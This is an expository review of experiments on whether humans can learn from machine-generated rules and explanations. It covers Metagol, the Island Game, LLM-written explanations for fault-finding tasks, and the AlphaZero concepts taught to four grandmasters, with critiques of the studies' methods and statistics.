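Teaching can even make decisions worse for a while. Suppose that in some town, repayment depends twice as strongly on debt as on income, but a trainee believes that only income matters. A program can draw her attention to one of the two for each applicant. In standard units, let income and debt vary independently with a variance of 1, and let the quantity she has to predict be income minus twice debt. Her average squared error is then as follows:

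| What the program points out | Before she understands debt | After she understands debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 4 |
| Debt | 5 | 1 |

If the program points out income, she uses it correctly and misses only the effect of debt, which has a variance of 4. If it points out debt, she ignores it and has to guess, so her error is 5. Once she has learned what debt means, her error falls to 1. Compared with pointing out income, pointing out debt adds 1 unit of error for each applicant she assesses while learning and removes 3 for each one afterwards. If she needs 30 applicants to learn, the next ten offset the added error. But a program designed to get the best decision on each case would always point out income, and she would never find out that debt matters.

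### Rules that a machine has worked out

Some systems produce a rule that people can study, so researchers can apply Michie's criterion by testing whether people learn more from the rule than from the data behind it. Muggleton and colleagues tried this with 43 cognitive-science students who knew Prolog, a language in which programs are written as logical rules. They disguised the "grandparent" relation as a fact about chemistry. Students saw observations about invented substances and test results showing whether a reaction gave off heat. The learning program Metagol had found the correct rules from the same information.

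Only one of the 22 students who tried to find the rules themselves succeeded. The other 21 then answered questions about the relation and scored an average of 1.76 out of 7. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24. Practice does not explain the improvement, because students who received the rules without first looking for them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. In this case, people could use the machine's rules but could rarely find them from the same examples.

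It is less clear that the students had learned the rule. Muggleton and colleagues' measure of comprehension requires the rule to be out of sight, but they don't report removing the rules during the test. In another of the paper's experiments, the rules reappeared with the questions. The score of 5.24 may therefore measure how well students could apply a rule in front of them rather than what they could remember.

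The other experiment, with 78 students, supports the earlier suspicion that people can apply a definition without recognising it. The 23 students who misnamed the disguised grandparent relation still averaged 5.04 out of 7, compared with 6.56 for the 50 who named it correctly. Students who misnamed "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, did much worse, averaging 3.08 compared with 5.75 for those who named it correctly.

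### When an explanation leaves people worse off

The finding that machine-made explanations can do harm comes from experiments in which Lun Ai and colleagues tried to teach people a game. They first used noughts and crosses in three trials and found no consistent effect, partly because most adults already play it well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, which has nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the rows, columns and diagonals of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

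A learning program worked out rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. Two of the rules use pairs. A pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning combination whose third place is free. In the two-move rule, the player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. In the three-move rule, the player creates one pair, anticipates the opponent's reply, and then sets up a position where the two-move rule applies.

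The main comparison involved two groups of 29 online participants with middling scores on a first test. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, but one group also saw the program's rules, in words and highlighted on the board. Everyone then took a second test without explanations. The group that had seen the rules did better on two-move wins (*p* = 0.028), but the rules made no difference on one-move wins. The two groups had started out equal on three-move wins, but the group that had seen the rules got worse at them (*p* = 0.005).

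Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first is that a learner can search only so many possible rules. They estimate the number of possible rules as

*mⁿ* · *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of clauses (separate statements) in the rule, *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* is the number of basic notions, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. For this game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2. There are about a million possible rules with four clauses, and about 34 billion with seven. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers put the limit at two clauses for online participants and four for a small group of students. The three-move rule has seven, and nobody described it well.

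The second limit is that following the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins is to make the move that wins, so it saves no work.

The idea fits the results, but the researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiments it is supposed to explain, and only one of the three rules exceeded it. They think people did worse on three-move wins because they had learned only part of the rule. This seems likely, since someone who knows only half of a strategy may follow it instead of their own judgement. Similarly, a person who vaguely recalls that the bank subtracts "half of something" could make worse predictions than one who just assumes that high earners get loans.

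The second test used rotated and flipped versions of the positions in the first. This rules out copying a remembered answer, but it does not show that players could use the strategy in another game.

### Carrying a strategy to other problems

In 2025, Muggleton, Ai and colleagues tested whether people could apply what a machine had taught them to new kinds of problem. Participants looked for one faulty part in an electrical circuit, and learned to choose the test that would rule out about half the remaining possibilities, whatever its result. They then had to find faults in new circuits, a blockage in water pipes, and a number in an ordered list. The same strategy solves all three tasks, although they look different.

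The researchers scored each choice by the information it could be expected to provide. If a test splits the possibilities so that the smaller part contains a share *p* of them, the score is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With eight parts that could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four scores 1. A split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. When no test in a problem scored 1, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test did.

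A group of 40 people practised without explanations, 42 read short explanations by experts, and 62 read explanations from language models. For the language-model explanations, a learning program first found logical rules for the task. Two coding models put these rules into plain English, and a reasoning model combined the results. Three models then rated the explanations, and the researchers checked the top quarter themselves. Several highly rated explanations ignored how the circuit was connected, a serious mistake, so the researchers chose others.

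The explanations made no significant difference on circuits (*p* = 0.32), pipes (*p* = 0.85) or lists (*p* = 0.41), even though the two groups that received them had also seen helpful highlights in their feedback during practice. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

The researchers then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanation (*p* = 0.046) or language-model explanations (*p* = 0.038). On the other two tasks, a similar advantage appeared only after a further split by reading time. It appeared among slower readers on lists and faster readers on pipes, on the harder problems. With so many possible subgroups, some differences are likely to arise by chance. The circuits result is worth testing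 again, but the evidence that the strategy carried over to pipes or lists is very weak.

Muggleton and colleagues suspect that the language models' explanations were too long. The experts had stated the main decision rule briefly, while the models' explanations were wordier and more structured. Language models used as judges rated explanations in this style above the fixed templates that people had learned from in two earlier experiments, including the Island Game. They marked the templates down for lacking context and depth.

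This shows that a high rating from a language model does not guarantee that people will learn. It does not quite show that the judges favoured the less effective of two texts, because the reported comparison was with the old templates, and the experts' explanations served as the judges' reference answers. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better. Finding out would require another test with people, since the ratings did not reveal the problem the first time.

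### Planning with a model, then working alone

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, tested with 118 people whether more capable language models are better teachers. Each person first talked with a model about strategies for solving a problem, then had to carry out a solution alone, so they could not copy one from the model.

People tended to do better after working with models that scored higher on standard benchmarks, but there were marked exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability, which developers will have to improve deliberately. Some of the exceptions could be due to chance, since each model worked with only a fraction of the 118 people. Still, benchmarks measure whether a model reaches the right answer, which it can do by steps that it never explains or that a person cannot follow.

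A person who has not understood the plan will get stuck in the second phase. But this tests less than Muggleton and colleagues' experiment with circuits, pipes and lists, because someone can understand a plan well enough to carry it out without knowing how to plan the next solution.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A model that plays chess far better than any human may contain knowledge that no human could teach. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts had developed inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four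 of the world's best players.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue. For each position, the network produces a long list of internal values. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, which is a list of weights for these values. They find and select concepts in four steps.

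The researchers first choose chess positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and keeping the positions where the two prefer different moves. The versions differ because of what AlphaZero learned late in its training.

**2. Find a vector.** They take the line of play that AlphaZero chose and a worse line that it considered and rejected. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's internal values after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the values after *t* moves of the rejected one. They then look for the vector *v* that solves

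min ‖*v*‖₁  such that  *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻  for every *t* up to *T*

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every move. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, and keeping it small sets most weights to zero, so the vector contains little that is irrelevant. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that is at least as good as all nearby ones is also the best overall. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which makes a meaningless vector less likely to fit.

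A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so a working version has to require a positive gap. Suppose the network had only three internal values and the required gap were 1. After one move, the chosen line exceeds the rejected one by 2, 1 and 0 on the three values, and after two moves by 2, 0 and 1. The solution is a weight of 0.5 on the first value and zero on the others, which gives a gap of 1 both times, so the concept would be whatever the first value measures.

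**3. Check that the concept can be taught.** For each vector, the researchers collect other positions, called prototypes, that satisfy its inequalities. They take an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions. They train this "student" on some prototypes and test it on the rest. Students improved much more this way than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

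**4. Check that the concept is new.** The researchers rebuild each vector twice, once from patterns in AlphaZero's games and once from patterns in grandmasters' games. They keep the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns fit better however many patterns they use. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts survived both checks.

The check for novelty is the least convincing of the four. It compares patterns in the late layers of AlphaZero's network, where even familiar ideas may take an unfamiliar form. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. A vector that matches human games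 poorly might therefore still represent something grandmasters know. The grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's moves, which is better evidence of novelty.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to place White's bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six, and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not advanced the pawn.

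Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
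|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the roughly seven times that the reported figures imply. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the result is much less certain than reported.

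The main alternative explanation is that the grandmasters simply started looking for strange moves, having just seen a dozen or more solutions in which AlphaZero made a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible because they search for unusual ideas anyway. But the players' remarks, such as one calling an idea "not natural", suggest that the moves were unusual even for them.

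A control group of other grandmasters could have separated the two explanations. They would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for unrelated concepts and then taken the same final test. If they had improved just as much, the gain would have come from a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the student networks, by training some on random positions, but not for the grandmasters.

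Schut and colleagues call their study of four players a proof of concept. It shows that very strong players can learn to predict more of AlphaZero's moves from a few examples, without any explanation in words. The study doesn't establish that the players learned the particular concepts behind the vectors, or that weaker players could do the same. The researchers also don't report retesting the players later or checking whether AlphaZero's ideas appeared in the players' own games.
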